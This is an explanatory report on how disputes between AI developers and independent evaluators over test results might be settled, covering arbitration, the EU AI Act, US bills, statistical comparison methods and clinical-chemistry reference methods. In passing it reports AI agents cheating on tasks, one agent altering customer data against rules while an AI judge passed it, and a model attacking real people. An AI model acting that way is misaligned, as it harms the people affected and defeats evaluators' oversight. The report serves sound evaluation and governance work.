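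"More likely than not" may not be the right standard when safety is at stake. Suppose, for illustration, that rejecting a sound warning does ten times as much harm as upholding a false one. If *p* is the probability that the warning is sound, the arbitrator should uphold it whenever 10*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). In a dispute over which of two models is better at mathematics, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. A single standard for all audits would therefore suit some disputes badly. However, the parties would probably disagree about how much worse one mistake is than the other.

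Access limits what an arbitrator can decide. An arbitrator who receives only the written record can judge whether the auditor followed its protocol, but would probably need the checkpoint, the harness and the full transcripts to judge whether the model has the disputed ability. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to document their work well enough for another auditor to reproduce it. Such documentation helps only if the arbitrator, or an expert the arbitrator appoints, gets the same access as the original auditor.

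Arbitration may also be too slow. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A three-month arbitration could easily produce a ruling on a system that the company had already replaced. The ruling might still affect the auditor's reputation or the scoring rule in the next audit, but only if people heard about it, and arbitration is usually private.

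### A database that keeps both results

Some disputes may not need a ruling if readers can see why the numbers differ. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public repository that stores evaluation results from many sources in one format. By 4 May 2026 it held more than 200,000 aggregated results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

One example is LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta. One source reported that it scored 63.7 on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and another reported 48.8. Chance can't explain the gap, because with about 14,000 questions the standard error is less than half a percentage point. The scores differed because they came from different evaluation harnesses. The repository keeps both as valid records and shows the discrepancy in the accompanying data, so readers don't need to find a blog post to learn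 about it.

Each record shows who ran the test, whether they were the developer or an independent party, how they accessed the model, and which settings they used, where known. If a setting is unknown, the contributor leaves it out instead of filling in a default that may be wrong, and the record marks it as missing. Contributors can also attach the individual prompts and answers. A reader could then see whether two evaluators disagree because the model gave them different answers, which would make the dispute about test conditions, or because they scored the same answers differently.

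Accepted records are permanent, so neither the developer nor the evaluator can have an unwelcome score removed. If a record contains an error, the maintainers add an explicit correction or retraction and leave the original in place.

The maintainers have the final say on contested decisions, but only about the repository itself. Its automatic checks establish that a record has the required fields and the right types of data, so a wrong score in the correct format will pass. The repository also accepts incomplete records, because a stricter rule would exclude many existing results. This is sensible for a broad collection, but two conflicting scores may both lack the detail needed to explain why they differ. The repository can't do much for tests whose contents must stay secret, such as FrontierMath or questions about biological weapons.

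### The European Commission

The EU's AI Act gives a public authority real power over a contested evaluation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, working through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can proceed roughly as follows:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. (A systemic risk is, broadly, one of large-scale harm from the most capable models.)
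3. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.
4. It can demand access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code.
5. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

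A developer that refuses access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the Commission can set deadlines and impose these fines, it has much more leverage than a private evaluator such as METR, which had to negotiate for what it saw of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model may pose a concrete risk in the EU. The Commission can also choose evaluators from the panel. Implementing rules it adopted in March 2025 allow up to 60 members. Convincing the panel is probably the most promising official route for an outside evaluator whose findings a developer has dismissed.

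The developer has procedural rights at each stage. Before the Commission imposes a measure, it must normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond, although in an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards. It must also give reasons for the measure. Before it imposes a fine, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The Act does not give the same rights to an outside evaluator whose report started the investigation. Companies that build products on a model have an explicit right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, but evaluators as such do not.

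The EU's courts have the last word on the Commission's decisions. The Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. A developer can also ask the EU courts to annul other binding decisions, and usually has about two months to do so. The judges tend to leave the Commission some room for judgement on technical matters. They check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion, but they would be unlikely to run a benchmark themselves. A developer would therefore do better to show that the Commission tested the wrong checkpoint than to argue that another harness would have been somewhat fairer.

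The Act explicitly puts the burden of proof on the developer for one question about capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so belongs in the systemic-risk category, if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but its arguments have to be sufficiently substantiated, and the Commission can reject them. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays in the category. For fines, the burden is on the Commission, which has to establish that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

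The Act requires the Commission to specify, in further implementing rules, how it will run evaluations and select experts, and what safeguards will apply before it imposes a fine. A general right to be heard helps a developer much less if the developer cannot see the transcripts behind a finding or ask for a second run with a different harness. Rules that cover such details would do more to settle disputes over evaluations than the Act's general powers.

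OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance. Signatories generally promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The code calls for giving evaluators appropriate access but doesn't define this in much detail. The developer therefore first decides who is qualified and how much evaluators need to see, and the AI Office can question those decisions later.

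Even the Commission would not settle every dispute. It has to decide whether a developer complies with the Act and whether a model poses a systemic risk. The two FrontierMath scores for o3 did not obviously bear on either question, so the Commission would have had little reason to intervene. Mythos 5's attacks on real people would have given it a much stronger reason.

### California and New York

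US state law relies mainly on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts the heaviest duties on developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator or accept an evaluator's findings. An earlier version would have required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

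A dispute over an evaluation could still reach a California court indirectly. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. If a developer announced that outside testers had found no serious danger, when one tester's report described one in detail, the state's attorney general could sue for up to $1 million per violation. The court would have to look at the evaluation, but only to decide whether the developer had misrepresented it.

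The law exempts statements that a developer makes in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances, which probably covers most honest disagreements about harnesses and scoring. This seems fair, since a company shouldn't face a penalty for criticising a bad test, but it means a court could find for the developer without finding that the evaluator was wrong.

A developer can also violate SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework. If the framework promises extra safeguards once a model passes a certain test, a dispute about the test becomes a dispute about compliance. Developers can reduce this risk by promising in the framework, for example, to act only when their own staff conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so an evaluator with a strong complaint has to persuade that office to act.

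New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's law in most respects. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large frontier developers and publish annual reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The new office could become a useful place to send disputed findings, but neither state has specifically assigned anyone to decide between an evaluator's result and a developer's.

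### Washington's voluntary system

The federal government already examines frontier models, though no law requires developers to cooperate. Roll Call reported that shortly before 4 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. Developers may be under more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a proposed requirement for government approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, officials may already have the final word on some releases, though no statute sets out how a developer can contest their judgement.

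The administration also has an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so an auditor can't use it to force a company to accept a finding.

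It is also unclear what the new controls will cover. The companies are to monitor certain "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report on the agreement, notes that nobody has fully defined them. The same report describes independent committees, due by 31 January 2027, that will review how well each company carries out the accord. The companies will set up these committees and hire the auditors themselves. Both can still be useful, since companies hire their financial auditors too, but the arrangement is a weak basis for settling a dispute with the company that pays.

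### Four federal proposals

Congress has three serious frontier AI bills before it, and Anthropic has circulated a fourth proposal. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July as H.R. 9925, would have required independent audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, appeared in early December.

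Hashim and colleagues find that all three congressional bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who does the testing and who has to act to stop a release. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

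| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can stop a release | Likely outcome if the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government | Release goes ahead |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Release waits |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Depends on who must show that the model meets federal standards |
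| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | A court, at the government's request | Release goes ahead |

The last column is an inference from how each proposal would work, and the final wording of a law could change it, but it probably shows the most important difference for a disputed evaluation. If a result were as uncertain as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, the MONITOR Act would require the developer to resolve enough of the doubt to obtain approval, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove imminent catastrophe, which it almost certainly could not do with such a result.

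Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Involving a court has some merit, since a regulator can misread an evaluation or act for political reasons, and a judge would hear both sides before the government blocked a product. The main problem is the threshold, because evaluations of frontier models rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent, even when they give good reason for concern. A court could also face conflicting reports from evaluators, with no licensing system to help it judge their competence. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws, so other parts may change as well.

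The choice of evaluator affects who could credibly hear an objection. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, a private organisation would do the testing, so a developer could take a disputed result to a regulator that had not run the test. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model and the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to block it. A developer that objected would be asking the government to overrule its own evaluators, and would probably put more hope in the courts.

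Unless a bill sets its own rules for appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act would govern a lawsuit against the regulator. Under that law, a court normally asks whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and gave a rational explanation for its decision. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical findings. If the regulator had ignored a developer's evidence that the answer key was wrong, the developer could win, but the court would usually send the decision back to the agency and would not announce the correct score itself.

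None of these proposals could settle a dispute soon. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, while the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. For much of those 18 months, the government might be able to halt a model without having a settled way to test one.

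## When is a difference between two results large enough to need settling?

Two careful laboratories rarely get the same number, so a gap between a developer's score and an evaluator's is not automatically a dispute. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores and to investigate "substantial discrepancies", but it doesn't say how large those are. Measurement laboratories have numerical tests for whether two results differ too much, but the tests can give different answers about the same two results.

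In an invented example, a developer and an evaluator give the same checkpoint the same 200 tasks, which test a hazardous capability such as breaking into computer networks. Each runs every task once on its own setup. The developer reports that the model solved 110 tasks (55%), and the evaluator reports 128 (64%).

### Is the gap larger than the stated uncertainty?

Calibration laboratories often use the E_n number, which is the difference between two results divided by their combined expanded uncertainty. An expanded uncertainty, *U*, is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives an interval with about 95% confidence:

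E_n = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*U*₁² + *U*₂²)

If E_n is between −1 and 1, the results are compatible. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet from a European network for analytical chemistry, describes using E_n to compare a laboratory's result with a value assigned by the organiser of a comparison. The same calculation works for two laboratories when neither has special authority, but an E_n outside that range then doesn't show which of them is wrong.

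In the example, the developer's standard uncertainty is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, and the evaluator's is 3.4 points. If the two results are independent samples, their difference has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.4²), or 4.9 points. Doubling that gives 9.8. E_n is therefore 9 / 9.8, or 0.92, so the results are only just compatible. With 240 tasks and the same two percentages, E_n would be 1.01.

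OpenAI reported a score of 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath, and Epoch AI reported 11%. If both had used 300 problems, E_n would be about 3.2, so chance was not a plausible explanation for the gap. The largest gap in Epoch's GPQA comparison was one standard error, which corresponds to an E_n of 0.5.

E_n depends on both sides stating their uncertainty honestly. If a laboratory overstates its uncertainty, its results will be compatible with almost everyone else's, and if it understates it, it will get into needless disputes. METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon came with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, so a developer could have claimed 30 hours without contradicting it. The interval was that wide because the tasks could establish little about such a capable model, so compatibility with it would not have confirmed the developer's claim.

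### Do the two setups perform differently on the same tasks?

The calculation above doesn't use the fact that both sides ran the same 200 tasks. Some tasks are hard for the model on any setup, and this shared difficulty can't explain why one score is higher than the other. A paired comparison removes it by taking the difference between the two results on each task.

| | Solved on the developer's setup | Not solved on the developer's setup |
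|---|---|---|
| **Solved on the evaluator's setup** | 98 | 30 |
| **Not solved on the evaluator's setup** | 12 | 60 |

The two setups agree on 158 tasks, which reveal nothing about which setup gets more out of the model. On the other 42, the evaluator's setup succeeded alone 30 times and the developer's 12 times. If the setups were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and the split should be close to 21 each. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

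χ² = (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 7.7

Equally good setups would produce a split this uneven only about 0.55% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.0055). An exact calculation, which is better for small counts, gives 0.8%. Either way, the setups almost certainly differ. Pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from 4.9 points to 3.2, so a gap that looked compatible with chance no longer does.

AI researchers already use this test. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for particular applications, used it to compare two ways of migrating software, one that handles whole files and one that splits them up, and found no clear difference (*p* = 0.208).

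McNemar's test assumes that the tasks are independent, so a problem that affects many tasks at once can make its result misleading. If an outage at the company hosting the model caused ten of the 30 failures that occurred only in the developer's run, leaving out those tasks would change the split to 20 to 12 and raise *p* to about 0.16.

The test also doesn't show which score is closer to the truth. If the model had cheated on 18 of the 30 tasks that it solved only on the evaluator's setup, both sides would have 110 genuine successes. But the paired comparison gives the parties a list of 42 tasks to review together, which is probably more useful than the *p*-value. This requires task-by-task results, but developers often publish only a total.

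### Is the gap unusual for laboratories using one method?

Testing laboratories also ask how much competent laboratories normally disagree. The international standard ISO 5725 gives a rule for this, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003) reproduces the relevant part in full. The rule uses two standard deviations. The repeatability standard deviation, σ_r, measures the scatter of results within one laboratory. The reproducibility standard deviation, σ_R, measures the scatter between laboratories and includes the scatter within each one.

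If two independent results each have a standard deviation σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2. For a normal distribution, 95% of differences fall within 1.96 times that, or 2.77σ. The standard rounds this to 2.8, because it wanted a rule of thumb that people without statistical training could apply:

- repeatability limit: *r* = 2.8σ_r, for two results from one laboratory
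- reproducibility limit: *R* = 2.8σ_R, for one result from each of two laboratories

Suppose the developer and the evaluator followed the same written protocol, and earlier trials of it had shown a σ_R of 4 points. The reproducibility limit is 2.8 × 4, or about 11 points. The 9-point gap is within this limit, so the disagreement is ordinary for this protocol. Under the standard, the parties could quote the average, 59.5%, as the final result.

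Running the tests more times might not change this. If σ_r is 2 points and each side averages five runs, the standard's formula gives a limit of about 10 points. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 9.7, because most of the variation comes from differences between laboratories, which repeating tests within a laboratory can't average out.

When a gap exceeds the limit, the standard treats both measurements as suspect, not just the one that looks odd. It gives three possible causes: a systematic difference between the laboratories, a difference between their samples, or a wrong estimate of σ_r or σ_R. To find a systematic difference, each laboratory can test the other's sample. For AI, the two sides could exchange harnesses instead, since they already have the same checkpoint. If the developer also gets about 64% with the evaluator's harness, the harness probably explains the gap. If it still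 gets 55%, the parties should check the servers, settings and scoring.

The standard limits the rule to standardised methods with known standard deviations. This is a serious obstacle for AI, because a developer and an evaluator commonly use different harnesses and budgets. When they do, the gap between their results doesn't show whether either of them carried out its own method competently.

| Test | What it can establish | Result in the example |
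|---|---|---|
| E_n number | Whether the gap is larger than the uncertainty the two sides stated | 0.92: compatible |
| McNemar's test | Whether the setups perform differently on these tasks | *p* ≈ 0.0055: they differ |
| Reproducibility limit | Whether the gap is unusual for laboratories following one protocol | 9 points against a limit of 11: ordinary |

These results don't contradict each other. The setups perform differently, and laboratories that follow this protocol routinely differ by that much. The reproducibility limit, if there is one, helps show whether the evaluator made a mistake, and the 42 tasks are the place to start improving the protocol. E_n is most useful when only two published scores and their error bars are available, as is usual for an outside reader.

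### How much do AI tests vary in practice?

The 4 points in the example are invented, and the real figure would depend heavily on the test. The best recent measurements concern repeatability.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require a model to use software tools. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The ISO formula gives a repeatability limit of about 15 points, so a single team could get 60% on one run and 74% on the next even if nothing went wrong.

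Part of this variation came from the scoring, because LiveMCPBench uses a language model as a judge, and the judge writes new criteria for each task in every run. Tasks in the same run may also have tended to succeed or fail together. If they had been independent, the standard deviation could not have been more than about 4.7 points, and it was 5.4. But 23 runs are too few to be confident about that difference.

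Results on other tests vary much less between runs. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can operate particle physics software, repeated its tasks five times on each of ten model deployments. The standard deviation on the 28 main tasks averaged about 1.3 points, which implies a repeatability limit of 3.5 points. The least stable deployment had a standard deviation of 2.8 points. All ten ran on local servers, so the result may not apply to models that an evaluator accesses through a developer's API.

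A gap of 9 points would therefore be unremarkable between two runs of LiveMCPBench but very surprising between two runs of most HEPToolBench deployments. No single number of points could define a substantial discrepancy for every test. An evaluator has to pay for repeated runs of the particular test to measure how much its scores vary.

*Beyond Leaderboards* has a stricter rule than ISO 5725. It reports a difference between two setups only if the difference is larger than the range of repeated scores within each setup. This guards well against false alarms but misses many real differences. With five repeats per setup, the true difference has to be about 5.8 standard deviations for the rule to detect it 80% of the time. For a test as noisy as LiveMCPBench, that is 31 points. The rule also becomes less sensitive as repeats are added, because the range of scores tends to grow with the number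 of repeats. It would be a poor rule for safety disputes, where missing a real difference can be worse than a false alarm.

Scores can also vary with the harness, the hosting company and the programming interface used to run the test. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model's score on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, differed by 23 percentage points depending on the interface. OpenAI reported a difference of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from a similar choice. Both companies have an interest in persuading testers to use their own interfaces, but an evaluator could check either claim cheaply by running the test both ways.

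Even the number of tasks can differ. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477 and another laboratory counted the missing 23 as failures, the model's score would fall to about 67%.

An evaluator can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a language model judge 2,160 simulated customer service conversations. When it judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of cases. In 11 conversations that human annotators examined, the AI agent had changed a customer's data against the rules, for example by cancelling an ineligible reservation. The judge passed at least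 10 of these conversations.

### Has anyone measured reproducibility between laboratories?

No published study appears to have estimated a reproducibility standard deviation for an AI evaluation in the ISO sense, with several laboratories independently following one protocol on one model. Some papers use "reproducibility" to mean something else. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of answers about bird flu, uses it to mean consistency across rewordings of a question. GPT-5 was more consistent across rewordings (0.962 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it answered an identical prompt repeatedly (0.932). Under the ISO definitions, results could be more consistent between laboratories than within them only by chance, because the variation between laboratories includes the variation within them.

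The closest thing to a reproducibility study is a series of joint tests by government institutes. The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. Its first finding, according to what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, was that small differences in method can have a large impact on results. A reproducibility study would measure this effect, but the finding does not include the standard deviation a laboratory would need to set a limit on acceptable differences between results.

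The network ran a second exercise in February 2025, on several languages and cybersecurity, and a third in July 2025, on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on the third, says that the institutes wanted to understand problems of method first, so test results were not the main focus. This order was reasonable, since there is little point in measuring how well laboratories reproduce an unsettled method. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a review published in November, found no later joint exercise by the network, though Singapore and South Korea ran a smaller one on their own, on agents that leak sensitive data. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) warn that automated and human evaluators may reach different verdicts on the same task.

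Even a well-designed exercise needs a fair number of participants. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If three laboratories each produced one score, with a standard deviation of 4 points across the scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true σ_R would run from about 2 to 25 points. The reproducibility limit could then be anything from 6 to 70 points, which is too wide a range to settle a dispute. With nine laboratories and the same standard deviation, the interval for σ_R would run from about 3 to 8 points.

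ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes how to run such an experiment. AI institutes could probably follow much of it with a stable checkpoint and a fixed protocol. Until they do, a developer and an evaluator can calculate E_n and compare their results task by task, but neither can show whether a gap is normal for competent laboratories.

### What if the result is close to a limit?

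A gap matters more when something depends on whether the model is above or below a threshold. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards if the model's true success rate on tasks like these is above 60%. The developer's result of 55% is below that threshold and the evaluator's 64% is above it, so it seems somebody has to decide who is right.

Metrologists would first ask for the decision rule, which states how to allow for uncertainty when comparing a result with a limit. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) reproduces guidance on this from JCGM, the committee behind the vocabulary of metrology. Under the simplest rule, called simple acceptance, both sides agree that the uncertainty is small enough and then ignore it, so an item passes if its measured value is within the limit. But if the measured value is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50%.

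A laboratory can pass an item that should have failed. The guidance calls the chance of this the consumer's risk, because the buyer usually bears the consequences. The chance that the laboratory fails an item that should have passed is the producer's risk. When the test is for a dangerous capability, the public bears the consumer's risk and the developer bears the producer's risk.

A guard band, which is a margin between the real limit and the score a laboratory uses to decide, shifts the balance between these risks. With guarded acceptance, an item passes only if its score is inside the limit by that margin. A common margin is twice the standard uncertainty, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing any item to at most 2.3%. Guarded rejection puts the margin on the other side of the limit, so an item fails only on clear evidence. In the JCGM's example, police use a radar with a standard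 uncertainty of 2% to enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at 107 km/h or above.

In the AI example, suppose the parties choose 95% confidence. The developer's 55% has a one-sided upper bound of 55 + 1.645 × 3.5, or 60.8%. This is above 60%, so the result does not show that the model is under the limit. Showing that would have required a score of 108 tasks or fewer, and the developer's score was 110. The evaluator's 64% has a lower bound of 58.4%, so it does not show that the model is over the limit either. That would have required a score of at least 132 tasks.

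| Decision rule | Developer's result (110 tasks) | Evaluator's result (128 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | No extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| Guarded acceptance, 95% | Extra safeguards | Extra safeguards |
| Guarded rejection, 95% | No extra safeguards | No extra safeguards |

The disagreement about the score affects the outcome only under simple acceptance. With either guard band, both results lead to the same decision, and the parties could act on it without settling whose number was better. They do need to agree on who should bear the risk of a mistake, and they should do so before the test, when neither side knows which rule will favour it.

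The JCGM guidance treats this choice as a business or policy decision, since it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Passing a model only when the chance that it is over the limit is below 5% treats a missed hazard as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard. The developer's result alone implies a chance of about 8%, assuming no other evidence about the model, so the model would fail. If a missed hazard were only ten times as bad, as in the earlier arbitration example, the cut-off would be 9% and the model would narrowly pass. Any exact ratio is hard to defend, but publishing one would at least let people challenge it.

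Food testing has a useful precedent. IFST's *How to Interpret Laboratory Results* (2021), from a British professional body for food scientists, says that an accredited laboratory must agree the decision rule with its customer before reporting a pass or a fail, and warns customers not to keep retesting until they get the result they expect. Retesting would quickly undermine a guard band. A model with a true rate of exactly 60% would have about a 5% chance of scoring 108 or fewer on 200 fresh tasks, but a developer that tried five fresh sets and reported the lowest score would have a 23% chance of getting a result that low.

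A guard band covers only the sources of uncertainty that the parties include in it. The developer's upper bound of 60.8% accounts for the choice of 200 tasks but not for differences between laboratories. With σ_R at 4 points and σ_r at 2, those differences have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and including them would raise the bound to roughly 63%. The guidance also assumes that a laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic effect it knows about. If the developer's harness was too weak to show what the model can do, the 55% result is too low, and a margin calculated from random variation won't reliably make up for that.

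## Can a reference method decide which result is right?

A reference method is a thoroughly studied method whose results laboratories use to judge those of other methods. Medical laboratories have used such methods for decades to settle some disagreements, mainly about how much of a well-defined substance a sample contains. But a reference method can't settle what laboratories ought to measure. This limit matters a lot for AI because some of the largest gaps between results come from different definitions of success.

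### From a definition to a patient's result

Suppose two hospitals measure the cholesterol in one blood sample and get different results. Chemists can find out which result is closer to the truth, because each should lead back through a series of comparisons to an agreed definition. They call this series a traceability chain:

1. Experts define the measurand, in this case the concentration of cholesterol in serum, the liquid part of clotted blood.
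2. A specialist laboratory measures it with a reference method. Many of these methods add a known amount of a heavier form of the same molecule, then use a mass spectrometer to find the ratio of the two forms. This is too slow and expensive for everyday testing.
3. The laboratory uses the method to assign a value to a reference material, such as a frozen batch of serum.
4. A manufacturer uses the reference material to set the values of its calibrators, the samples of known concentration that it sells with its test kits.
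5. The hospital's analyser compares the patient's sample with the calibrator.

Each step adds uncertainty. If the standard uncertainty is 1% for the reference material, 1.5% for the manufacturer's step and 3% for the hospital's measurement, the patient's result has a standard uncertainty of √(1² + 1.5² + 3²), or 3.5%. Halving the reference material's uncertainty would reduce the total only to 3.4%. A better reference method would therefore make this patient's result only slightly more certain, although it could matter in a dispute about whether a kit's results are 2% too high on average.

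The Joint Committee for Traceability in Laboratory Medicine (JCTLM) checks nominated reference methods, materials and laboratory services against international standards and publishes a database of those that pass. Three international bodies, representing metrology, clinical chemistry and laboratory accreditation, set it up in 2002. The committee doesn't measure disputed samples or rule between laboratories, but the parties to a dispute can look up a method that its experts accepted before anyone knew whom it would favour. EU law also requires manufacturers of medical tests to trace their calibrators to a reference method or material of higher order where one exists.

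### HbA1c, one molecule with several scales

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerned the main blood test for monitoring diabetes, which measures HbA1c. HbA1c is haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, with glucose attached. It rises with blood glucose, so a single test reflects a patient's average glucose over the previous two to three months.

Laboratories measured HbA1c in many ways (more than 20 by the early 2000s), and the methods gave different results for the same blood. This did little harm while doctors mainly wanted to know whether a patient's value was rising or falling. But evidence from the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial, a large North American study, published in 1993, later allowed doctors to link particular HbA1c levels to the risk of complications. Doctors wanted to treat patients to a target of about 7%, which was of little use if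 two laboratories could report 7% and 8% for the same blood.

The American solution was to make every laboratory's results match the trial's. The trial's laboratory had separated haemoglobins on a column of resin called Bio-Rex 70 and reported the size of one peak in the output. A US committee concluded that this method was not good enough to be a primary reference method and that nobody could prepare a pure standard for it, but proposed it as an interim anchor. The National Glycohemoglobin Standardization Program (NGSP) then built a network of laboratories around it to help manufacturers calibrate their kits. This worked fairly well. By 2001, results from different laboratories agreed much more closely, according to *Implementation of the HbA1c IFCC unit from the laboratory to the consumer* (2021), an account of New Zealand's experience.

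According to the same account, the weakness of the American scale was that the Bio-Rex peak included other substances that came off the column at about the same time as HbA1c. The network had made laboratories' results agree with each other and with the trial's, but those results overstated the amount of HbA1c.

The International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine (IFCC) defined HbA1c by its molecular structure, as haemoglobin with glucose stably bound to the first amino acid of the protein's beta chain. Its scientists prepared pure HbA1c and pure haemoglobin without the glucose, and mixed them to make calibrators. Their reference method uses an enzyme to cut short fragments from the ends of the beta chains, separates the fragments, and counts those with and without glucose. The federation's member societies unanimously approved the method in 2001.

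The new method gave lower results. In 120 people without diabetes, the average was 3.3%, or about 5.2% on the American scale. A treatment target of 7% on the American scale would become 5.3% on the new one. Confusing the two scales could seriously harm patients, because a patient with 7% on the new scale would have 8.6% on the American scale, well above the target.

Clinicians had a good reason, apart from habit, to resist the new numbers. According to NGSP's *IFCC Standardization of HbA1c*, the federation's results have the advantage of accuracy, while the American results relate directly to clinical outcomes and treatment goals. The federation's scale didn't exist at the time of the trial, so the trial had not shown what happens to patients who measure 5.3% on it. The American number measured the molecule less accurately, but doctors had better evidence for using it to choose a dose.

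### The master equation

What made a compromise possible was a simple relationship between the scales. Between 2001 and 2003, laboratories from the international and national networks measured the same 28 pooled blood samples, and the results for each pair of scales fell very close to a straight line. Chemists call the formula for this line a master equation. With the federation's later unit, millimoles of HbA1c per mole of haemoglobin, it is:

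NGSP (%) = 0.0915 × IFCC (mmol/mol) + 2.15

Multiplying a result of 48 mmol/mol by 0.0915 gives 4.39, and adding 2.15 gives 6.54. An American laboratory would report this as 6.5%, the usual threshold for diagnosing diabetes.

The 2.15 in the equation comes mostly from the other substances in the Bio-Rex peak, which add roughly the same amount to everyone's result. With both scales in percentages, the slope would be 0.915 rather than 1 because the column does not cleanly separate HbA1c from the neighbouring peak.

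Glucose measurements give some independent support for this explanation. In the trial's data, the line relating average glucose to HbA1c reaches zero glucose at an HbA1c of about 2.2%, close to the 2.15 in the master equation. A later study of 507 people gives 1.6%, so the close match is probably partly luck. Still, both studies suggest that the American scale would show some "HbA1c" in blood with no glucose.

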